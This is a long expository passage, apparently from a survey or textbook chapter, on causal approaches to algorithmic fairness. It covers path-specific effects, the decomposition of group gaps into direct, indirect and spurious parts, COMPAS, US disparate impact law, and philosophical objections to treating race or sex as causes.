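In both models, two thirds of people take maths under A = 0 and one third under A = 1. Everyone who takes maths gets an engineering degree, and nobody else does. The employer accepts anyone with either qualification and tosses a coin for the rest. With A = 0 throughout, it accepts two thirds of people outright and half of the others, or five sixths in total.

When A changes to 1 along the degree path only, everyone in model 1 has either the maths record or the degree, because each person takes maths under exactly one value of A. The employer accepts them all. In model 2, the last third still has neither, and the acceptance rate stays at five sixths. The path-specific effect is therefore about 17 percentage points in model 1 and zero in model 2. We can't tell the models apart by experiment, because an experiment gives each person only one value of A.

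*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states the general criterion in three parts. A variable R is a recanting witness if it meets all of these conditions:

- A chosen path leads from A to R.
- A chosen path leads from R to the outcome.
- A path that was not chosen also leads from R to the outcome.

Avin and colleagues prove that if the graph has no unobserved common causes, experiments can determine a path-specific effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. In that case, we can always separate the chosen paths from the others at the arrows that leave A. The counselling example passes, because the two influences part ways at A and share every arrow after school subjects. (Linear models are an exception to the rule. If A shifts R by the same amount for everyone, then a person's R under one value of A determines their R under the other.)

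*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) restates mediation as a question about manipulations that a future randomised trial could carry out, which avoids combining values from two worlds. For example, an auditor could change the sex stated on an application form but not the applicant's education. The paper proves that this approach stays closely tied to the nested definitions unless there is a recanting witness.

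### Splitting the demographic parity gap

Natural and path-specific effects cover only directed paths, so they cannot account for a gap that includes spurious association. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, illustrate this with a company sued for religious discrimination. The company hires only highly educated people, in a society where education makes people less religious, and none of its employees are believers. The expert witness finds that the usual measures of causal effect are all about zero, because the entire gap comes from education, a common cause of religious belief and hiring.

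Zhang and Bareinboim's solution is to get from one group's selection rate to the other's in steps, each of which changes one thing. The earlier hiring example, in which religion (A) affects degree subject and region affects both religion and test scores, shows how this works:

| | Acceptance rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| People with A = 0, as they are | 15.2% | |
| The same people, with A = 1 on the arrow A → Ŷ only | 15.2% | Direct: 0 points |
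| The same people, with A = 1 on every directed path | 22.8% | Indirect: 7.6 points |
| People with A = 1, as they are | 37.2% | Spurious: 14.4 points |

The employer does not look at religion, so the second row is the same as the first. In the third row, the share of people with relevant degrees rises from 40 to 60 percent, but their pass rate stays at 38 percent because they still come from the same regions. The last step swaps these people for the other group, whose pass rate is 62 percent.

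Zhang and Bareinboim call the result the causal explanation formula. In the notation used here, with DE, IE and SE for the direct, indirect and spurious effects, it is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = DE(0→1) − IE(1→0) − SE(1→0)

The three terms are

- DE(0→1) = P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)
- IE(1→0) = P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0)
- SE(1→0) = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

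The minus signs appear because IE and SE are measured in the reverse direction, from A = 1 to A = 0. IE(1→0) is the second row of the table minus the third, or −7.6 points, and SE(1→0) is the third row minus the fourth, or −14.4 points. Subtracting them gives 0 + 7.6 + 14.4 = 22 points. The formula holds for any model, linear or not, because the intermediate rates cancel when we add the steps.

However, the size of each part depends on the order of the steps. Zhang and Bareinboim give a second version of the formula that swaps the groups first and then changes A. In the hiring example, people with A = 1 would have an acceptance rate of 24.8 percent if A were 0 on every directed path. The spurious part is then 24.8 − 15.2 = 9.6 points, and the indirect part is 12.4. Both versions are correct, but the spurious share of the gap is 65 percent in the first and 44 percent in the second, so an employer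 who wanted to blame regional schooling would prefer the first.

If the data include all the common causes and mediators, and nothing unobserved links them, we can estimate each part from ordinary records. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, which used a logistic model with a threshold, the gap of 0.352 consisted of a direct part of 0.075, an indirect part of 0.046 and a spurious part of 0.231. They conclude that removing the spurious association would reduce the gap most, to 0.121. In another simulation, the gap was below one point because direct and indirect parts of about 80 points each offset each other.

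### Three classifiers with the same error-rate gap

The causal explanation formula does not apply to equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true label. In a companion paper, *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim extend the formula to error rates. They argue that US discrimination law makes this necessary because plaintiffs have to connect a disparity to a particular practice.

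Their first example has a sensitive attribute A, a common cause C and a mediator M, which are all 0 or 1. A always equals C, and M always equals A. One classifier copies A, another copies M and the third copies C. Everyone with A = 1 gets a positive prediction from all three, and nobody with A = 0 does. Among people with Y = 0, the false positive rates are therefore 100 and 0 percent in each case, although the classifiers work in entirely different ways:

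| Classifier | Gap in false positive rates | Direct part | Indirect part | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ŷ = M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ŷ = C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zhang and Bareinboim use three thought experiments about people with the same true label y to define the parts. For COMPAS, these people would be defendants who did not reoffend, with A = 0 for white defendants and A = 1 for black defendants.

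- **Counterfactual direct error rate.** We take white defendants who did not reoffend and change only the race that the classifier receives. Their criminal records and other features stay as they are.
- **Counterfactual indirect error rate.** We leave the race input alone, but give the same defendants the criminal records they would have had if they were black and still did not reoffend.
- **Counterfactual spurious error rate.** We compare white and black defendants who did not reoffend, after giving both groups the same race on every directed path. Any remaining difference comes from background characteristics that race does not influence.

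With ERᵈ, ERⁱ and ERˢ for these three quantities, the decomposition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = ERᵈ(0→1) − ERⁱ(1→0) − ERˢ(1→0)

As before, the signs arise because ERᵈ(0→1) measures a step away from the white defendants' actual rate, while the other two measure their steps in reverse. The parts in the table above already include the minus signs, so they add up to the gap.

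The thought experiments hold the true label fixed at y, so they exclude influence that passes through the label. All three parts are therefore zero in the earlier clinic model. In the collider model, where the lender ignores A, the direct and indirect parts are zero, and the whole gap in true positive rates is spurious.

### When the data do not determine the parts

The earlier lender model, in which 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women have a steady job (X) and therefore get a loan, is harder. Its true positive rates are 86 percent for men and 73 percent for women, a gap of 13 points. The direct part is zero. To find the indirect part, we have to know how many of the women who would repay would have a steady job if they were men, and that depends on how each person's two possible job statuses are related:

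| Assumption about women | Indirect part | Spurious part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those with a steady job would also have one as men | 9 points | 4 points | 13 points |
| Having a job as a woman says nothing about having one as a man | −13 points | 26 points | 13 points |

Under the first assumption, a third of the women without a steady job would have one if they were men, which brings the total from 40 to 60 percent. Under the second, 60 percent of the women who would repay would have a steady job if they were men, fewer than the 73 percent who have one now. Both assumptions fit the same data and experiments, but the indirect part has a different sign under each.

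There is a spurious part, even though the model has no common cause, because we look only at people who would repay. Sex and a person's noise term both affect job status, and repayment is a descendant of job status, so conditioning on repayment makes sex and the noise term dependent.

Zhang and Bareinboim give a criterion that is sufficient for estimating all three parts from ordinary data. Some set of observed variables must block every non-causal path between A or Y and the features that A or Y influences. If one of those features directly causes Y, the arrow from the feature to Y is such a path, and nothing can block it. A model that meets the criterion therefore cannot use any mediator that directly causes the label, such as having a steady job in the lender's model. Most forecasts use mediators of this kind.

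### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Zhang and Bareinboim used simulated data with known equations, so they could compute the parts without the criterion. They trained one classifier for accuracy alone, a second with the gap in false positive rates limited to half of the first classifier's gap, and a third with each of the three parts limited to half of its value in the first classifier.

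| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap | Direct part | Indirect and spurious parts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 | −0.857 |
| Gap halved | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 | −0.858 |
| Each part halved | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 | −0.430 |

The second classifier halved the gap without changing accuracy, but only by using A more heavily to offset the indirect and spurious parts, which stayed the same. Someone who considers direct use of the attribute the worst kind of discrimination would say that the constraint made things worse. The third classifier had the same gap with a direct part less than a third as large, but its accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

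These figures conflict with the equations for the simulated data, which imply that the groups are equally large and that 82 percent of each has Y = 0. A gap of 0.476 in false positive rates would then mean wrong predictions for at least 19.5 percent of people, but an accuracy of 90.4 percent means that only 9.6 percent of predictions are wrong. Either the equations or some of the results must be wrong. The danger does not depend on the experiment, because limiting the sum of three parts does not limit any one of them.

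The second experiment used the COMPAS data to predict reoffending from race, prior convictions, and demographic information such as age and sex. Zhang and Bareinboim wanted to keep the direct part below one percentage point.

| Features | Constraint | Accuracy | Size of gap | Size of direct part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With prior convictions | None | 74.6% | 7.7 points | Not estimated |
| With prior convictions | On the gap | 73.7% | 0.5 points | Not estimated |
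| Without prior convictions | None | | | 6.6 points |
| Without prior convictions | On the gap | | | 1.5 points |
| Without prior convictions | On the direct part | 72.1% | | 0.1 points |

Prior convictions are a mediator and, in Zhang and Bareinboim's graph, a cause of reoffending. Including them violates the criterion, so the method could not estimate the direct part for the first two classifiers. When prior convictions were left out, the method could estimate the direct part, which was 1.5 points with a constraint on the gap, slightly above the limit, and 0.1 points with a constraint on the direct part itself. The classifier with a constraint on the direct part was 1.6 points less accurate than the one that used prior convictions and had a constraint on the gap.

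The experiment was only about the direct part of the gap, so removing prior convictions was not necessary. The formula defines the direct part for white defendants who did not reoffend, with all their other features as they are. Anyone who can run the classifier can therefore measure it by changing the race in those defendants' records and comparing the predictions, whatever the graph looks like. With prior convictions included, the data would still not show how the rest of the gap divides into indirect and spurious parts.

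### A separate figure for every path

*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) divides a gap more finely, assigning a contribution to every open path between A and Ŷ, directed or not. To avoid choosing an order, the method switches the paths from one value of A to the other in every possible order and averages the results. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. In the hiring example, the path through degree subject would contribute 10 points and the path through region 12, each halfway between the two figures from the causal explanation formula.

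For equalized odds, Pan and colleagues condition on Y, which opens paths where Y is a collider, such as A → X₁ → Y ← X₂ → Ŷ. They assign each of these paths its own contribution, whereas Zhang and Bareinboim count them all in the spurious part. Pan and colleagues also fit separate equations for each value of Y for how the features depend on A. This avoids the problem with the lender model. A → X → Ŷ is the only open path in that model, so it is assigned the whole 13 points. But an equation fitted to people who would repay describes only the association between sex and job status in that group. It can't be used to work out what job a woman in the group would have had as a man, so the 13 points are not a causal effect in Zhang and Bareinboim's sense.

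Pan and colleagues tested the method on the demographic parity gap in several datasets. On COMPAS, the sum of ordinary path-specific effects differed from the gap by about 60 percent, depending on the type of model, while the sum of the contributions their method calculates differed by 6 to 15 percent. The path from race through age to the prediction had the largest contribution, 0.109, compared with 0.066 for the path through prior crimes. However, race does not change anyone's age. The arrow from race to age in their graph reflects different age distributions among black and white defendants in the data, which might come from who gets arrested. The method measures how much of the gap passes through age, but it takes the direction and meaning of each arrow from the graph.

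## Which mediators may carry the attribute's influence

The size of an effect does not show whether it is acceptable. If sex changes an employer's decisions by 4 points through degree subject, someone has to decide whether degree subject justifies the difference. Chiappa and Isaac regard this as an ethical and sociological judgement that a dataset alone may not settle, but they give a rule for choosing a statistical criterion based on that judgement.

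### From fair and unfair paths to a criterion

The rule looks at the directed paths from A to the true label Y, whereas the path condition looks at those from A to Ŷ. Someone labels each path as fair or unfair, and the labels determine which criteria make sense:

| Paths from A to Y | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|
| All unfair | Demographic parity |
| All fair | Equalized odds or calibration |
| Some fair, some unfair | Neither equalized odds nor calibration |

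Demographic parity makes the prediction independent of A, so it removes all the unfair influence when every path is unfair. If every path is fair, the prediction may carry A's influence, but it should agree with Y equally well for every group. Equalized odds and calibration are unsuitable if even one path is unfair, because a perfect predictor satisfies both and still reproduces the unfair influence. When some paths are fair and others are unfair, demographic parity is also a poor fit because it removes the fair influence. Chiappa and Isaac instead measure the effect along only the unfair paths.

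The rule is only approximate. Demographic parity also removes spurious association, which Chiappa and Isaac do not count as unfair. When all paths are fair, the rule does not determine whether to use equalized odds or calibration, and a predictor can rarely satisfy both. That choice depends partly on the direction of the arrows. Someone could call the influence of sex on the label fair in both earlier examples, yet of these two criteria, the clinic that tests for a disease satisfied only equalized odds and the lender that approves people with steady jobs satisfied only calibration.

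### Arrest as a label

The dispute over COMPAS was about whether to judge its scores by error rates or by calibration. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the false positive rate for black defendants was almost twice the rate for white defendants, and COMPAS's developer replied that the scores were calibrated. Both sides took the record of who reoffended as given.

Chiappa and Isaac argue that race unfairly influences the record of reoffending, because police concentrate on a few neighbourhoods. In their graph, race affects recorded reoffending through prior arrests and through a direct arrow, which stands for the unobserved neighbourhood. If either path is unfair, neither equalized odds nor calibration is the right criterion, so their incompatibility no longer matters.

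A moderate difference in policing could explain the recorded reoffending rates of 52 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Suppose that 60 percent of each group actually reoffended, and that police caught 87 percent of the black reoffenders and 65 percent of the white ones. The records would then show those rates. A model that predicted the records perfectly would satisfy equalized odds when measured against them, but it would have flagged 87 percent of black reoffenders and only 65 percent of white ones.

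The published false positive rates, which describe people with no recorded reoffence, would also be misleading. Under the same assumptions, a third of the white defendants in that group and a sixth of the black defendants would have reoffended without getting caught. Nobody knows the real proportions, because the data don't include offences that police never discover.

### The case for keeping the label

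These objections apply to labels that mismeasure the outcome or reflect an injustice. The clinic's label, whether a person has the disease, does neither. The disease is more common among its male patients than its female patients. If sex could not influence the diagnosis even through illness, the clinic would have to miss more ill men or treat more healthy women.

Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, discuss police searches for contraband. They assume that race influences characteristics that affect whether people carry contraband, and they treat this path as fair. The outcome test, a standard check on the police, compares how often searches of each group find contraband. If searches of minorities succeed less often, police may be searching them on weaker grounds. The label in this test is possession of contraband, which does not depend on the officer's opinion of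 the person. But the data used to train a model might record only whom the police searched. If officers applied a lower threshold to minorities, that label would reflect their discrimination. The label for the same task can therefore be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on whether it records possession or searches.

If the label is acceptable, equalized odds is useful because it prevents a predictor from widening the label's gap between groups. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) prove this for labels with two values in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*. It follows from the earlier formula for the gap in selection rates, (TPR − FPR)(p₁ − p₀), since TPR and FPR differ by at most 1. Someone who accepts the gap in disease rates between men and women can therefore be sure that the clinic's diagnoses don't widen it if they satisfy equalized odds.

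The causal version of the criterion is less helpful for forecasts such as COMPAS. Even if arrests measured offending perfectly, designating the label as a permitted mediator would not permit the path from race through prior arrests to the score. Anyone who considers race's influence on reoffending a legitimate basis for the score has to defend prior arrests as a permitted mediator in their own right.

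### When a legitimate mediator follows an unfair link

A mediator can be relevant to a decision even if the attribute influenced it in an objectionable way. Chiappa and Isaac consider choice of department at a university like Berkeley. Rejecting women more often because of the departments they chose could be fair when judging the college's responsibility but unfair when judging society's, because overt or covert discouragement may have kept women out of some departments.

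The unfair link can also come after the mediator. Chiappa and Isaac mention a college that lowers admission rates in the departments that women prefer. Suppose a college has two equally demanding departments that each admit 40 percent of applicants. Department 1 receives applications from 80 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men, and the rest apply to department 2. The college cuts the admission rate to 20 percent in department 1 and raises it to 60 percent in department 2. It now admits 28 percent of the women and 52 percent of the men, although men and women who apply to the same department have equal chances of admission.

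When department is designated, the path condition holds in both cases, because one designated mediator makes the whole path acceptable, wherever on the path that mediator comes. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) adopt the same rule in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*. They distinguish explaining variables, which can justify a difference, from proxies, which cannot. In their example of hiring discrimination by political belief, a record of community service is an explaining variable and a home address is a proxy. If people's addresses affected their opportunities for community service, the path through both would be acceptable.

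There is a good argument for this rule when the decision maker does not control the earlier link. A hospital needs surgeons who can operate, even if medical schools chose their students unfairly. The hospital did not cause the unfairness, and hiring less skilled surgeons would harm patients. But suppose an employer gives most of its training places to men and then promotes the people with the most training. Training is relevant to the promotion, but the employer itself made it unequal. If training is designated, the promotions still satisfy the path condition. The causal graph could be the same in both cases, because its arrows do not show who is responsible for them.

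The rule is harder to defend when the unfair link comes after the mediator. A college may legitimately consider department, but that does not justify whatever admission rates it sets for each department. To object to the rates, we need a standard for how much influence the mediator may carry.

### Business necessity in US law

US employment law has a similar idea of a legitimate mediator. A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disproportionately excludes a protected group. Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The National Law Review describes how a case proceeds:

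1. The plaintiff identifies a practice that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

Duke Power had required a high school diploma or passing scores on two tests, in a state where black workers had attended segregated schools. It lost because it had not shown that these requirements were related to job performance. The unfair link, from race to schooling, came earlier in the path, but the court based its decision on whether the later variable, the diploma or test score, was relevant to the job, much as the path condition would. Under the third step, a job-related test can still be unlawful if another test would serve the employer as well with less disparity. The path condition has no counterpart to this step.

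These steps remain in the statute, but the federal government has turned against the doctrine. An April 2025 executive order made enforcing the doctrine a low priority for agencies. That December, the Justice Department removed it from the rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* reports that the consumer finance regulator now requires evidence of intentional bias in lending cases.

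In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment regulator's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Under the office's proposed reading of Title VII, summarised in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and courts would presume that background checks and aptitude tests are job-related. Almost every mediator an employer uses would then be allowed to carry the attribute's influence. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts.

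The changes also affect particular mediators. In October 2026, the employment regulator voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on employers' use of criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The same month, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a school admissions case. It will decide whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment law.

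### How much influence a necessary path may carry

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, build business necessity into a causal criterion that limits the size of each effect. They divide the gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts, using the causal explanation formula from the previous section. Someone decides which parts are necessary. The predictor must then meet one of two requirements for each part:

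- If the part is unnecessary, it must be zero for Ŷ.
- If the part is necessary, it must be the same size for Ŷ as it is for the real outcome Y.

Plečko and Bareinboim use the term "causal predictive parity" for the requirement on necessary parts. This requirement is stricter than the path condition, which does not limit how much influence a designated mediator may carry.

In the earlier lender example, sex changes the repayment rate by 12 points, from 44 percent for women to 56 percent for men. But the lender approves all applicants with a steady job and no others, so sex changes the approval rate by 20 points. The lender satisfies the path condition if job status is designated, but sex affects approval by 8 points more than it affects repayment. If the lender instead gave each applicant a score equal to their chance of repaying (80 percent with a steady job and 20 percent without), the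 average scores would be 56 percent for men and 44 percent for women, the same 12-point difference as in repayment.

A lender can now say that sex may affect lending only to the extent that it affects repayment. The lender could not express this by designating repayment as a mediator.

### Between demographic parity and calibration

If no part is necessary, all three must be zero, and demographic parity holds. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that if every part is necessary, the result is calibration, which they call predictive parity. Treating only some parts as necessary produces criteria between these two. On this view, the conflict between demographic parity and calibration is a disagreement about which influences are necessary.

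To connect calibration with matching effects, they split the calibration gap into two terms, for graphs with no common causes. For people with a predicted score of s, and using averages instead of probabilities, the gap is

E[Y | A = 1, Ŷ = s] − E[Y | A = 0, Ŷ = s] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A = 1, Ŷ = s] + (E[Y₀ | Ŷ₁ = s] − E[Y₀ | Ŷ₀ = s])

The term E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A = 1, Ŷ = s] is the effect of A on the real outcome for people in group 1 with score s, which the designer cannot control. The term in brackets depends on how the predictor responds to A, and it must cancel this effect for the predictor to be calibrated.

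For example, suppose A = 1 raises a person's skill by 5 points, and job performance equals skill plus luck. If an employer scores people by skill, the scores are calibrated, because people who score 50 perform at 50 on average in both groups. Those in group 1 would perform at 45 if A were 0, so the effect is 5 and the term in brackets is −5. Now suppose the employer subtracts 5 from every score in group 1. Demographic parity holds, but people in group 1 who score 50 now perform at 55 on average. The term in brackets is zero, and the calibration gap equals the effect the employer removed.

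However, calibration and matching the effects are different conditions for yes-or-no decisions. The lender's approvals are calibrated but exaggerate the effect of sex. The lender could match the effects with a lottery that gives applicants with a steady job an 80 percent chance of approval and others a 20 percent chance. But then 71 percent of approved men and 64 percent of approved women would repay, so the approvals would not be calibrated.

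### Applying the rule to COMPAS

Plečko and Bareinboim test their rule on data from Broward County. In their graph, race may influence juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, and these mediators influence reoffending. Age and sex are associated with race but are not effects of it. They imagine a court that accepts differences due to age and sex, but not the direct influence of race or its influence through the mediators. Only the spurious part is therefore necessary, not the direct or indirect parts.

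They compare COMPAS with their own predictor, trained on data with the direct and indirect effects removed. The table gives each part's contribution to the gap between non-white and white defendants, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Part of the gap | Recorded reoffending | COMPAS | Adjusted predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
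| Indirect | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Spurious | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

COMPAS fails the court's test because its direct and indirect parts are clearly above zero. The adjusted predictor passes. For both predictors, the difference between the spurious part and the one for recorded reoffending could be due to chance.

A more lenient court would probably reach the same verdict on COMPAS. If the court accepted the direct effect on the scores as a business necessity, that effect would still have to match the direct effect on recorded reoffending, which is about zero. If it accepted the indirect effect, that effect would still exceed the one on recorded reoffending by 2.7 points. Business necessity could excuse some of the gap in the scores, but the total gap is about 17 points, compared with 8 points for recorded reoffending.

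The near-zero direct effect on reoffending does not rule out the direct arrow from race to the record in Chiappa and Isaac's graph. The confidence interval includes small effects, and two biases could offset each other. If heavy policing inflates black defendants' prior records, then a black defendant with two priors may have committed fewer offences than a white defendant with two priors, and be less likely to reoffend. Heavy policing also makes an arrest more likely for any new offence, and the estimated direct effect combines the two biases. Causal predictive parity does not solve this problem, because it uses recorded reoffending as the standard for necessary effects and so carries over any bias in the record.

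In another experiment, Plečko and Bareinboim varied which effects they counted as necessary while always removing the direct effect. Permitting none gave the smallest demographic parity gap and the largest calibration gap. Permitting both the indirect and spurious effects had the opposite result and made predictions more accurate. Permitting the spurious effect alone made little difference, so most of the trade-off came from the decision about criminal records. Plečko and Bareinboim call the choice in their main example arbitrary and expect social consensus and law to settle it in practice.

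### Influence that the label did not have

The gap between groups was larger in the lender's approvals than in repayment, even though the lender used a relevant feature and did not discriminate against anyone with a steady job. Ashurst and colleagues call this kind of problem introduced unfairness, and measure it as the size of the gap in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the labels.

In the paper's hiring example, 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women have a degree in maths, and everyone else has a degree in statistics. Mathematicians have a 51 percent chance of passing a test, and statisticians have a 49 percent chance, so the pass rates for men and women differ by 1.2 percentage points. A model that predicts pass or fail as accurately as possible predicts that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails, which widens the gap to 60 points. If the model instead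 outputs probabilities and minimises squared error, it predicts 51 percent for mathematicians and 49 percent for statisticians, and the gap between the average predictions for men and women is still 1.2 points.

Predicting probabilities does not always prevent the problem. Ashurst and colleagues adapt an example from Chiappa and Isaac, in which a music school uses an entrance test to predict who will pass the final test. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. The final test is fair, and 95 percent of people with high aptitude pass it, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The entrance test is biased. All men with high aptitude pass it but only 90 percent of the women with high aptitude do, while 5 percent of people with low aptitude pass regardless of sex. The best predictions, with and without sex as an input, are as follows:

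| | Sex not an input | Sex an input |
|---|---|---|
| Men who passed the entrance test | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Women who passed | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| Men who failed | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Women who failed | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| Average for men | 52% | 50% |
| Average for women | 48% | 50% |

(Ashurst and colleagues print 1 percent for men who failed when sex is an input, but their assumptions imply 5 percent.)

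Half of each sex will pass the final test, so the label has no gap between the sexes. The model without sex as an input introduces a gap of 4 points, because it cannot account for the fact that a woman who failed the entrance test is more likely to have high aptitude than a man who failed. Adding sex as an input removes the gap. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this always works for the best predictor under any measure of error, such as squared error, for which the best prediction is the average label given the inputs.

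The remedy slightly lowers the prediction for women who passed the entrance test, which they might consider unfair. It also violates the path condition, whichever mediators we designate, because it adds the arrow A → Ŷ. A rule against any direct use of sex would therefore forbid the remedy, and the biased test would still influence the predictions.

Ashurst and colleagues also identify the graphs in which the best predictor can introduce a gap. The predictor must need a feature associated with A. Under squared error, A must also be left out of the inputs but still help predict the label once the features are known. To find out how common the problem is, they generated 1,000 random models that met the first condition, with yes-or-no predictions, and 1,000 that met all three. The best predictor introduced a gap of more than one percentage point in 20 percent of the first set and 16 percent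 of the second.

The same problem can affect a single path, even when the overall gap shrinks. Suppose degrees in maths and statistics are equally valuable, and reviewers give both a score of 5, then add a point for men and subtract one for women. If 80 percent of mathematicians are men and 80 percent of statisticians are women, a model trained to predict the reviewers' scores from degree subject alone gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4.

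If degree subject is designated a legitimate mediator, the model satisfies the path condition. The gap between men and women has also fallen, from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the model's. But degree subject had no effect on the reviewers' scores. The model gives statistics graduates lower scores only because more women study statistics, so the effect of sex through degree subject has risen from 0 to 0.72. Causal predictive parity would fail because the effect along this permitted path is larger in the model's scores than in the label.

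This can happen even if the reviewers are unbiased. Ashurst and colleagues change the example by replacing the reviewers' bias with coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men. A model given degree subject but not coding experience still marks statisticians down, including those who can code. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of proxy discrimination leaves open how to tell which variables are proxies, and Ashurst and colleagues suggest that an effect larger than the one in the label can help to identify a harmful proxy.

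## Whether the attribute can be separated from its mediators and proxies

To call a variable a mediator or a proxy, we have to draw it separately from A. This is usually easy for a variable like loan duration. But when A is race or sex, some philosophers and legal scholars argue that many supposed mediators are parts of A, so the arrows from A to them do not describe causes.

### The constitutive objection

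Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the objection in order to answer it. In outline, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision directly discriminates against someone by race only if the person's race caused the worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if we can intervene on it separately from the other variables.
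3. Race is a social construct, so we cannot intervene on it separately from the things that make it up.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The second premise, called modularity, is that the structural equations describe separate mechanisms. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged, which makes sense only if this premise holds. Path-specific effects also depend on modularity, because they are defined by changing A along some arrows and not others.

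The third premise relies on a distinction between causing something and constituting it. A cause comes before its effect, while a constitutive relation holds at a single time. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, give the example of August, which is part of summer in the northern hemisphere by definition and does not cause it. Similarly, Sunday Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. One Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing the religion, but if all Catholics went to a Saturday service at a temple instead, "Catholic" would mean something different. We could then no longer assume that its other effects would stay the same.

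Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race in the United States is this kind of category. Skin colour marks who belongs to which group, but slavery, segregation and unequal access to housing and jobs gave the groups their meaning. On this view, trying to isolate the effect of race is like trying to isolate the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay while holding the country's history, language and institutions fixed.

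Defining A as a purely physical trait would avoid the problem, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that such a trait would not explain why discrimination is a special kind of wrong. If an admissions officer dislikes attached earlobes and rejects everyone who has them, this is unfair, but it isn't like sex discrimination. The two would be more alike if schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and other institutions treated them differently too. So the social facts that make the arrow A → Ŷ objectionable are the same ones that causal graphs usually show as separate effects of A.

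Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider which theories of race would let us change a person's race and nothing else. There is nothing to change if races do not exist, and race cannot vary on its own if social relations constitute it. That leaves the theory that race is a biological attribute, which they consider scientifically outdated.

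### Department choice as a part of sex

In the usual graph of Berkeley admissions, sex (A) influences choice of department (M), which influences admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category. If choice of department is part of A, the arrow A → M disappears. Any influence of department on admission is then a direct influence of A, and designating department as an acceptable mediator cannot justify it.

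Whether department counts as a mediator or as part of sex determines which admission figures matter. Berkeley's six largest departments admitted 45 percent of the men who applied and 30 percent of the women, but the rate was 4 points higher for women after averaging the departmental rates with the same weights for both sexes. Someone who designates department as a mediator would compare the weighted averages, while someone who counts it as part of sex would compare the overall rates. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that whether it is wrong to act on a part of sex depends on a moral theory. But their view offers a way to criticise an imaginary college that cuts admissions in the department most women choose, which the path condition permits if department is designated as a mediator.

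Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also doubt that it helps to ask how a university would treat women if as many women as men applied to study mathematics. Mathematics might then no longer be a male subject, and being a woman would mean something different. This is a good argument against relying on interventions that change everyone's department, but it is weaker against changing the department on one application, because that leaves the reputation of mathematics as it was.

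### Perceptions and signals

Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed that researchers study the effect of perceived race. The intervention then changes what a decision maker perceives and leaves the applicant unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference research.

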